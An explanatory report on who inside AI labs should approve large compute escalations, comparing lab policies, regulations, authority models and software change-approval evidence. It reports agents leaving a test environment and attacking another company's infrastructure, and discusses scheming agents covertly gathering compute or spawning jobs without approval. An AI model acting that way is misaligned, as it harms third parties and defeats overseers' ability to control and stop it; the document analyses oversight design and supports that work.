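# Who should approve AI compute escalations: research team, security, executives or the board

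## What it means to approve more compute for AI

Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. A compute escalation is a request for substantially more of it than a project, a team or an AI agent already has. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task over many steps.) Inside an AI company, the research team doing the work, the security function, the executives or the board of directors could plausibly hold the power to approve such a request. Most companies have long had rules for who may approve a large purchase, but those rules fit compute badly because, besides adding to costs, more compute can change what an AI system is able to do and how much it does unsupervised.

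### What compute is and what more of it buys

"Compute" can mean either the hardware itself or the number of operations the hardware performs, as the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains. A chip's performance is the rate at which it carries out those operations. For dividing up chips inside a company, a handier unit is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip running for one hour. (GPU stands for graphics processing unit, the type of chip behind much of today's AI.) Because some chips are more powerful than others, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for AI companies to publish how they use their compute, would first convert every chip to a common unit.

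In a training run, software adjusts a model's internal numbers over a huge body of data until the model predicts that data well. Developers call the first and broadest stage pre-training. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and further training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference means running a trained model, whether to answer a customer or to take the next step in an agent's task. One inference request uses very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular model answers so many that the total can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. The law journal article also describes the stages after pre-training as using far less compute than pre-training, which may no longer be true of reinforcement learning at the leading labs.

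More training compute tends to produce a more capable model. Researchers have measured fairly smooth "scaling laws" that relate compute to a model's average prediction error, but particular abilities arrive less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2×10^22 operations of training compute. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. One counterargument is that all-or-nothing results are often what matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. On either view, an approver can use the size of a run to predict how far average error will fall more reliably than which new abilities will appear.

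More inference compute means more autonomous work, because a company can run more copies of an agent at once and let each run longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of agent computing a day in October 2026, at list prices, up 62 percent in a month. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000, roughly double the month before. By then each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day, eleven times the May level, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026).

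Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

### A request for 20,000 GPUs

Suppose a research team's agents used 2,000 GPUs for three weeks, or 1,008,000 GPU-hours. The team now asks for 20,000 GPUs for the same length of time, or 10,080,000 GPU-hours. At an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, the cost would rise from about $3 million to about $30 million.

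Thirty million dollars would get close attention at most firms, but it is about a third of one percent of Anthropic's compute bill for those six months. A company that routes requests by price alone might therefore send this one to a fairly junior manager, even though it means ten times as much agent activity.

Legal thresholds would not necessarily catch it either. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, and agents doing research are mostly inference and small experiments. (The EU's AI Act counts more broadly, and includes compute that generates synthetic training data.)

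### Five kinds of escalation

The most familiar kind of compute escalation is a larger training run. It can waste money if the run fails, but the more serious harm is that the finished model may be able to do something dangerous that its smaller predecessor could not, and nobody can test the model before it exists. A limit in GPU-hours also becomes less restrictive over time. The law journal article reports estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months, so the same allotment produces a stronger model each year.

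Extra compute for agents doing research, as in the 20,000-GPU case, need not produce a new model. The distinctive danger is loss of containment, in which an agent gets out of the environment its developers set for it. OpenAI's models did this when they left a test environment and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI заявила, что создала ИИ-стажера, способного самостоятельно проводить исследования*. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported. The amount of compute may have had nothing to do with that escape. But if each agent is as likely to go wrong as before, running ten times as many will lead to about ten times as many failures and give the people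 watching them ten times as much to read.

An agent might also ask for a higher budget itself. The labs have published little about this, but OpenAI estimates that its agents already succeed 35 percent of the time when researchers ask them to launch a training run. If an agent files a request through the proper channel, a person can refuse it. It is harder to deal with an agent that starts more jobs without asking. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study of how companies use their own most advanced models, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) worry that a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, could gather resources through its research work without detection. Dean and Larsen's scheme would at least create a record, because the log entry for each research job names the agent that started it and any further jobs and agents that it started in turn.

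People can misuse compute too. Stix and colleagues note that staff may have privileged access to internal models, which may lack the public versions' safeguards. The 2024 draft of *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's rules for federal agencies, says more generally that malicious insiders are better equipped to succeed because they know the systems. An insider could hide an unauthorised job in a large allotment with a vague purpose.

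Some escalations involve no new chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research (making models stronger), 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. These shares are hypothetical, but such uses do compete for compute. Anthropic describes its own compute as "a single, fungible pool". In Gan's baseline, research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so doubling the safety share by taking five points from capability research would slow that research by only about 5 percent. Moving the entire safety share to capability research would speed it up by about the same amount. Because the company buys nothing, a reallocation like this may never reach the people who approve spending.

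At the opposite extreme, a long-term capacity contract commits a great deal of money without being tied to a particular run. Anthropic told prospective investors that it expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, about 80 percent of it under terms that it cannot cancel or must pay regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. If demand falls short, the company pays for idle computers, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). The contract also affects later decisions. Once the company owes the money, refusing the 20,000-GPU request saves almost nothing, so the $30 million price gives it little reason to refuse. This effect depends on the exit terms. Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic can leave its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on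 90 days' notice after an initial period, while its leases with Broadcom allow no exit except on default.

### Six powers that are easy to confuse

Arguments about who should "control" compute often run together several different powers.

| Power | What its holder can do | In the 20,000-GPU case |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Ask for compute and make the case for it | The team's lead submits a plan |
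| Review | Examine the plan and give advice that binds nobody | A security engineer looks at the agents' network access |
| Approve | Give the yes without which the run cannot start | The approver releases the GPUs |
| Veto | Block a run that others favour, without being able to grant one | Security refuses although a vice president agreed |
| Stop | Halt work already under way | An engineer on call shuts the run down on day nine |
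| Audit | Check afterwards whether the controls worked | An auditor compares the job logs with the plan |

One person can hold several of these powers, and some combinations are harmless. For example, it makes sense for the team that requests compute to be able to stop its own run. Stopping a run requires someone who can act quickly at any hour, which a board is poorly suited to do. Approval can sometimes wait for a meeting. A company may also require two authorized people to agree before a run starts (dual authorization), which in practice gives each of them a veto but lets neither approve alone. A board with oversight can examine how executives decide on compute, and correct them, without ruling on individual requests.

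Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single person or system can request, approve, carry out and check it. *Separation of Duty (SOD)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example that whoever authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. An organisation can enforce this with fixed roles that no one may combine, or at the moment of action, as with a two-person rule that lets any authorised person take the first step but requires a different authorised person to take the second. Another NIST rule, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, bars security staff who administer access controls from also administering audit functions. For compute, that would mean whoever allocates GPUs should not control the record of who used them.

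The three lines model, from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), describes how an organisation divides responsibility for risk. Operating managers are the first line, who do the work and own its risks. Specialist functions such as risk, compliance and information security are the second line, who advise, monitor and challenge the first. Internal audit is the third line, which checks whether the controls work and reports to the board. The three lines operate at the same time, so a request does not pass from one to the next. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the current text, in the IIA's *Statements of Position*, dates from July 2026 and keeps the core structure. Under the model, internal audit should not approve compute requests, because auditors would then have to check their own decisions. The model does not specify whether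 a security team should be able to veto a request, and the IIA's earlier paper warned that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines.

### What an approver would need to know

Whoever decides on the 20,000 GPUs has to start with what they are for. The team's own label is weak evidence of this, because work on safety can also make models more capable. Dean and Larsen therefore count compute as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also helps safety. This strict rule removes the temptation to relabel capability work as safety work. The approver also needs to know which model the agents run on, because running ten times as many copies of an unreleased model is a different decision from doing the same with a well-tested public one.

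The next consideration is which tools the agents can use, whether they can access the internet, and whether they can start further jobs or change code that other teams depend on. A run with ten times the compute in a sealed environment may well be safer than the current run with an open internet connection.

The request may leave out the compute needed for monitoring. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports an OpenAI estimate that monitoring can take about 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored. If the whole run were inference, that would be about 2 million GPU-hours, or twice what the team uses now. An approver should ask whether the 10,080,000 GPU-hours include monitoring or whether it would be added to them. If the plan does neither, it probably assumes that monitoring will stay at its current size as the number of agents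 grows.

The extra 18,000 GPUs would also have to be taken from other uses. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, and in the first half of 2026 it took in almost $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers. At that average, moving the additional $27 million of compute away from customers would forgo somewhat less than $200 million in sales. The average probably overstates what the last few thousand GPUs earn, but the lost sales could still exceed the price on the request. If the chips came from safety research instead, the loss would not appear in the accounts.

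Finally, the approver needs to know who may order the run stopped, what would prompt that order, and how long the shutdown would take. Stopping a run is harder with agents, because an agent can start jobs that keep going after the original job has ended. A stop order works only if somebody can find all of those jobs, so a system for recording which agent started which job has to be in place before the run begins.

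## Who decides at the leading labs today

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have the main say over whether a model is safe enough to develop further or deploy. Anthropic's chief executive shares that decision with one other official, while OpenAI's takes advice from a committee. Neither company has published a rule on who may give a team more compute. Their public rules cover models and their risks, so those rules apply to a compute escalation only when the extra compute changes which model is in use or how dangerous it is.

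### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, took effect in July. Anthropic makes its main decisions under the policy through Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report explains what the company's models can do, what protections it has in place and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risks.

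At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft a report. Colleagues then check it for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment. The draft and the comments go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and make the resulting decisions about development and deployment. They then send the report, their decisions and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a separate body that elects a majority of Anthropic's directors.

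The board and the trust therefore learn of most decisions afterwards. They must approve the report only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the case for going ahead. The marginal-risk argument is that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose much the same danger. Extra scrutiny makes sense because every lab can make this argument about the others, and all of them could end up accepting a level of risk that none would have accepted alone. But the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role. In practice the CEO and the RSO probably do, even though the exception limits their own authority.

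Besides deciding on Risk Reports, the RSO approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions", checks major contracts against the policy, rules on how to interpret it and receives reports of violations. The RSO also oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets sufficient resources. Two of these duties could be read as covering compute. "Sufficient resources" might include GPUs for safety testing, and a multi-billion-dollar capacity deal is a major contract, although Anthropic's example is a deployment partnership. Neither duty gives the RSO a say over an ordinary research team's compute allotment.

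Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not specify what happens if the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) disagree. If both must agree, the arrangement is a form of dual authorization and the RSO has a veto. That veto is weaker if the CEO can replace the RSO, and the policy also does not specify who appoints the RSO or who can dismiss them.

In version 3.2 of the policy, released in April, Anthropic (2026) let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. The board's strongest formal power is approving changes to the policy. The CEO and the RSO propose the changes, and the board consults the trust before approving them. Directors also receive quarterly updates on alleged violations, and at least one director must receive any complaint about the RSO. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without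 redactions and could notice if the public version were misleading.

These processes are all slower than a compute request. A Risk Report covers released models and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports described, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic can start using such a model between reports. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the risks are significantly greater, and the next Risk Report must discuss how it decided to use the model. If the agents in the 20,000-GPU case ran on a model of this kind, their three-week run could end before the analysis was due. The RSO might well have approved the deployment beforehand, as the role requires, but the policy sets no procedure or deadline for that approval.

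Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had a trigger tied to compute. From October 2024, the policy called for a comprehensive assessment whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements from later stages of training. (Effective compute combines growth in compute with gains in algorithmic efficiency, so tripling both compute and efficiency increases it ninefold.) The trigger did not give anyone authority to approve compute. It would probably have missed the 20,000-GPU request too, because it tracked the compute used to train a model, not the number of copies running. Still, it made growth in compute a reason to reassess, whereas the current policy relies on a regular schedule and on judgments about each model's risk.

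### OpenAI

OpenAI's main document is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It defines a "High" and a "Critical" level of capability for each. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

OpenAI staff test a model and compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of leaders from across the company. The SAG judges how capable the model is and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster", so in the previous section's terms the SAG has the power of review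 but no veto. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any decision required of the group.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has the last word on one question, whether an ambiguous case falls under the company's Preparedness Framework. That could matter a good deal for compute. The framework covers significant new agents, even if OpenAI uses them only internally. It also covers changes in how the company deploys an existing model that are big enough that earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's examples are fine-tuning access, releasing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and major new features. Running ten times as many copies of the same agent is not on the list, but the list is only illustrative. A research team would presumably argue that only the quantity has changed. If the question reached the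 SAG, it could rule that the quantity is enough to require a new review, but it could not then block the run.

OpenAI's board oversees the process through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports from leadership. The board itself can reverse a decision or order a different course. Anthropic's policy gives its board no equally clear power to overrule, though its directors presumably have a board's usual authority over management. The companies also differ on marginal risk. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it confirms the facts rigorously, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, announces the change and stays more protective than the competitor. These conditions do not add a second approver. At Anthropic, a case that relies heavily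 on competitors' actions goes to the board and the trust.

OpenAI has said that it will replace the framework, but it seems not to have done so yet. In May 2026 it published a separate document for regulators and described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was preparing a new version after concluding that the original, mostly written in 2023, was out of date for models that can hack autonomously. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to class Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

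For Critical models, the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. It does not specify who orders the halt, or who confirms that the safeguards are adequate and lifts the halt. Presumably leadership does both, under the general rule that it makes final decisions. In emergencies, according to eWeek, a separate rule applies. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a security alert is a false alarm, and if they don't, the process that caused it stops.

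OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for regulators, mostly adds legal entities rather than decision-makers. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, where the Irish company's board oversees the risks. The chief information security officer, the head of preparedness, the general counsel and several others may propose changes to the document through a process run by the legal department. Material changes then go to the SSC and the Irish board for oversight. The framework does not give the security officer a vote on any particular model. If the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but the document does not identify the approver. For deployment decisions, it refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework*.

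More recent statements place checks closer to the point where a team uses compute. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", a full argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls these early guidelines and is still developing a framework to formalize them. Such a rule would come closest to requiring approval for compute, since a run without the documents would have to stop using its GPUs. But the requirement depends on the type of run, so a very large batch of agents doing inference might not need the documents, even though a small frontier run would.

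OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The reviewers' conclusions may go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees them. The word "may" means a model could advance without the SAG looking at it. The stages also fit compute escalations poorly. If a team goes from 2,000 GPUs to 20,000 with the same internal agent, the model stays in the same stage, so the increase would not by itself require a new review.

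All of these arrangements depend on the staff who run the tests and write the reports. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI still has the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded it in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remains. Disbanding the team would not change who formally approves, but it could change how much the SAG and the CEO know when they decide.

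### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The frameworks these four companies published in 2025 mostly leave decisions to senior management or internal councils. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version assigned corporate bodies, including its AGI Safety Council, to review and approve the response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. In September 2025, the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities. This is the closest of the four companies' rules to the 20,000-GPU case because it covers internal use and depends on scale.

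At Microsoft, the executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, made the final decision on deployment after receiving an assessment and a recommendation. At Meta, a leadership team could approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. xAI planned to name a "risk owner" for each main area of risk, which makes someone accountable but doesn't establish who approves decisions. California now requires large developers to review their frameworks every year, so some of these bodies and titles may have changed.

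### The EU code, California's law and the White House Accord

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Commitment 8 of the code's safety chapter deals with who inside a company is responsible for the most serious risks, and it separates four responsibilities:

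- Oversight of the whole process sits with a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- Ownership of the risks sits with the executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research, who can pass parts of it down to operational managers.
- Support and monitoring sits with an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development.
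- Assurance, which means checking that the process works, sits with someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

The code lets companies adapt this to their own structure, but a company that follows the pattern is presumed to have met the measure. The result is close to the three lines model, with a board committee above it. It makes a head of research responsible for the risks of a larger run and ensures that somebody without a stake in the run monitors it. It does not specify whether that person can block the run.

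Another measure under Commitment 8 requires management bodies to oversee whether the people with these responsibilities get the resources they need, including computing power, staff, money and information. This covers compute for managing risk, but the code has no matching rule for the compute that creates the risk. The measure would still be relevant to the 20,000-GPU request. If monitoring the agents takes another 2 million GPU-hours, whoever approves the run without providing them has created the kind of shortage that the management body is supposed to prevent.

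California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is binding but lets each company choose who decides. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes their internal governance practices and how they handle catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The approver could be the CEO, a committee or the board, as long as the company describes the arrangement and follows it.

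SB 53 uses compute as a test of which models the law covers. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not inference. The law also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An engineer worried about an oversized run could use the channel, but a three-week run might finish before the directors heard about it.

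In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the White House Accord, which is also voluntary. Its four commitments had no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed in December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

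The order of those dates suggests that the first board review could have little evidence to consider. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The standards and the board meeting share a deadline, so a committee could meet on time with no audit findings and with controls that had been in force for only a few days. Later meetings may well be more useful. The accord's timetable strengthens monitoring, audit and oversight, but leaves each company to decide who approves what.

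### Who approves the compute itself

None of these rules specifies who approves compute. Judging by the public documents, a team at Anthropic or OpenAI could get ten times as many GPUs for agents running on an already approved model without the RSO, the SAG or the board being told. The companies surely have internal rules for dividing up their chips. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a 2025 interview that senior leadership divides compute between research and products, the heads of research divide the research share among projects, and a small operations team moves GPUs around as needs change. By his account, executives set the large shares and research managers make most of the decisions a working team would notice. Outsiders can't tell how large a request must be before it has to be escalated.

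Both labs have been more specific about model weights. OpenAI's document for regulators lists multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased weights. In 2024, Anthropic described a similar, non-binding plan under which staff would get only temporary access, with a stated justification and another employee's approval. The likely reason for the difference is that a company cannot get stolen weights back but can usually take GPUs away again. Still, these companies know how to run dual authorization and could apply it to very large compute requests.

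Compute enters the frameworks indirectly, through the thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is whether a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. Running more copies of a model also speeds up research, so a large enough compute escalation could push the company over the threshold with no change to the model. Whoever approved the extra GPUs would then have made a decision that the framework reserves for the CEO.

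Anthropic's threshold counts a doubling in the pace of AI progress only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, as opposed to other factors such as more staff or more compute. That distinction is reasonable for a bigger training cluster, but it is much harder to apply to 18,000 additional GPUs running research agents, because they add both compute and automation.

Somebody also has to notice when a project's scale has changed, and neither company has publicly given anyone that job. Anthropic intends to collect logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models, a state it calls "eyes on everything". These logs could show that a team's agents had multiplied tenfold, but someone would have to set the system to look for that and have the authority to act on what it found.

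Anthropic recommends stricter rules for the industry than it commits to itself, and says it cannot promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally. It recommends that, once AI can automate research, companies have internal controls strong enough to stop any insider, including the CEO, from getting around their usage rules. The recommendation does not mention compute, but it would be hard to reconcile with letting one executive release a very large block of GPUs to a project without anyone else's agreement.

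The table shows how the two companies' published rules assign the powers from the previous section. Every row except the last concerns decisions about models and their risks.

| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it | The SAG assesses the model and its safeguards and makes a recommendation |
| Approve | The CEO and the RSO | The CEO or a designee |
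| Approve when the case rests largely on competitors' risks | The board and the LTBT must also approve | The CEO or a designee, under published conditions |
| Receive information | The board and the LTBT, promptly after approval | The SSC, which can also demand reports |
| Veto or overrule | The RSO, if both approvers must agree; no procedure for the board to reverse a decision | The board can reverse a decision; the SAG cannot block one |
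| Stop | No named person | Staff stop a process if they cannot clear an alert within 30 minutes; no named person for a wider halt |
| Audit | A third party checks compliance with procedures about once a year; outside experts review some Risk Reports | Outside auditors check security controls; OpenAI reassesses its framework for regulators every year |
| Approve compute | No named person or body | No named person or body |

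## The case for leaving approval with the research team

According to Greg Brockman, research managers at OpenAI already make most compute decisions once executives have divided up the large shares. One argument for keeping it that way, or for moving approval down to the team itself, is the team's knowledge of the work. In the 20,000-GPU example, the team has just spent three weeks watching its agents work. It knows which experiments failed for lack of compute and which were bad ideas, and it would probably be the first to notice agents wasting GPUs or behaving strangely. Another argument is that outside approval slows the team down, because its researchers have to wait while the approver learns what they already know.

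Busy executives often won't ask for this information, even though they could, and the research team may have less reason to gather it if someone else makes the decision.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its economic model, a superior and a subordinate (here, an executive and a research team) each put effort into finding out which projects are worth doing. If the executive finds out, they pick the best project for the company. Otherwise, they approve whatever an informed team proposes, because choosing blindly could turn out worse. The team then has real authority even though the executive has formal authority.

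Let E be the probability that the executive becomes informed and e the probability that the team does. The executive's preferred project is worth B to the company. The team's preferred project is worth αB on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the two sides' interests are closer. Leaving aside the cost of the executive's time, the expected value is:

- EB + (1 − E)eαB if the executive has formal authority
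- eαB + (1 − e)EB if the team has it

The difference between them is Ee(1 − α)B, so for a given amount of effort, formal authority benefits the executive only when both sides are informed and want different things.

Suppose B is 100 and α is 0.7. The team is informed 80 percent of the time, and the executive, who has many other requests to read, 10 percent. Executive approval is then worth 60.4 and team approval 58. But a team that nobody can overrule has more reason to become informed. If its chance of being informed rises to 84 percent, the two arrangements are worth the same, and above that team approval is worth more. The model also predicts that the executive will pay less attention after delegating, which would raise the break-even point slightly. If the executive is instead informed half the time, executive approval is worth 78, while team approval could not exceed 70 even if the team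 were always informed.

The case for the team is therefore strongest when an outsider would struggle to understand the request. Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to keep decisions they know well from experience and to delegate more innovative ones. A head of research can probably judge a larger version of a familiar training run, but may know much less about a new way of organising thousands of agents. Unfortunately, everyone, including the research team, also understands the dangers of the new arrangement less well.

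Giving executives formal authority can also discourage a research team from sharing what it knows. In the model, a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from the superior's shares less when the superior can overrule it, because a better-informed superior is more likely to do so. A research team might, for example, leave a worrying result from the first three weeks out of its request. When the team's interests are close to the executives', this problem disappears, and executive approval may even encourage the team to share more.

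Overload and urgency give the research team even more real authority, so an executive could sign every compute request yet decide very little. An executive with too many requests checks each one less, and when a decision would soon lose its value, the executive has time for only a cursory check. A team might even gain by submitting a project late if the executive would dislike it.

This is all theory, and it assumes that even a poorly chosen project is better than none, which is why the uninformed executive approves. That assumption fits dangerous projects badly. Aghion and Tirole point out that the result changes if one of the possible projects would cause a loss. The executive can then withhold approval until the team provides evidence that rules that project out. OpenAI's proposed safety documentation for frontier reinforcement learning runs would work in much the same way.

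The model also assumes that nobody knows in advance which choice is wrong. When everyone does know, as with embezzlement, closer checking improves behaviour. So the model supports letting a team judge whether an experiment is worth running, but not letting it certify that its agents have no unauthorised internet access.

Researchers who study high-reliability organizations, which do hazardous work with few serious accidents, have observed that urgent decisions tend to move to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever that person's rank. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call this pattern, seen on aircraft carriers for example, "deference to expertise". It supports listening to the research team, although a security engineer may know far more about whether the agents could escape. Because much of this research concerns decisions during an operation, it supports giving the team stop authority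 more directly than it supports letting the team approve its own request.

### Evidence from software teams

Software companies have long argued over who should approve changes to a live system, and some have collected data. For its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, asked almost 1,000 people who build and run software how quickly their organisations released changes, how often those changes failed and how quickly they recovered from failures. The best performers released several times a day, and at most 15 percent of their changes typically failed. The worst released between once a month and once every six months, and 46 to 60 percent of their changes typically failed.

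DORA found that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the worst-performing group if significant changes needed approval from a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board (a committee that reviews proposed changes). It also tested whether formal approval was associated with fewer failures and found no evidence that it was. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, had earlier reported that outside approval was correlated with slower releases and slower recovery but not with the failure rate, as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

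DORA's explanation is that approvals take time, so teams put more changes into each release, and large releases do more damage when they go wrong. Its data supported this. Compute approvals could have a similar effect. If every approval takes two weeks, a team has good reason to ask for 20,000 GPUs at once instead of adding a few thousand at a time. The approver then loses several chances to look at early results and refuse the next step.

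The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that change advisory boards at financial firms approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and that some rejected none in 2019, as Team Topologies also reports. This closely resembles the rubber-stamping in the economic model. However, teams may have dropped their weakest proposals before the boards saw them. Aghion and Tirole warn that this kind of self-censorship can mislead researchers who use the number of refusals to measure who has real authority.

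None of this establishes that outside approval causes poor performance. DORA surveyed people at one point in time, so it can't tell whether the approval boards or the failures came first. DORA itself notes that companies often add approvals after releases go wrong, which would produce the same correlation even if the approvals helped. Old, tangled software could also cause both the failures and the added approvals. DORA did check for effects of company size and industry, but it relied on respondents' descriptions of their own organisations and recruited them through mailing lists, social media and its own and its sponsors' contacts. The link between approval processes and performance was also statistically weaker than most of those in the study, although still significant at the 5 percent level.

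The problem may be reviewing every change. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that sending every change to a board did not correlate with better availability or failure rates, while effective change management correlated strongly with better availability. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* likewise recommends identifying high-risk changes early for additional scrutiny. It also warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications, a problem for any distant approver, even one who reviews few requests.

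A large training run also differs from an ordinary software change. In DORA's survey, a failure meant worse service that somebody had to repair, and the best teams could typically restore service within an hour. A company can stop a training run, but it can't recover the GPU-hours already used. If agents attack another company's systems during the run, as OpenAI's did in July, stopping them doesn't undo the attack. The survey covered frequent, repairable failures, so it provides little evidence on whether outside approval prevents rare, irreversible ones.

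### Error budgets

Google's engineers use error budgets to give software teams freedom within a limit. An error budget is how much a service can fail before its team must stop releasing changes. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes one for a fictional online game that aims to handle 99.9 percent of requests successfully. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 errors.

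While the game stays within that budget, the team can release changes under its normal policy. Once the game goes over, the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent other fixes until the game meets its target again. A single incident that uses more than 20 percent of the budget requires a written review. If people disagree about the calculation or what it requires, the chief technology officer decides.

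Under this policy, the team can make releases without outside approval, but a careless team soon loses that freedom. The team therefore bears some of the consequences of its own mistakes, which is an advantage over simply trusting it.

A GPU allowance differs from an error budget because it measures only the compute a team has used, not harm to users. A team could therefore stay well within its allowance and still let an agent escape. A closer equivalent would suspend a team's right to approve its own runs after a certain number of monitoring alerts. Even that would suit only small failures, such as a thousand failed requests in a game, which may be tolerable. No lab could reasonably allow each team a set number of escaped agents.

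### How many decisions central approval would involve

Central approval of everything would also be impractical because there would be too many decisions. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Infobae notes that some of this improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. By mid-October, over two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than 10 percent were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Requiring an executive to approve what each agent did would undo the benefit of delegating work to them.

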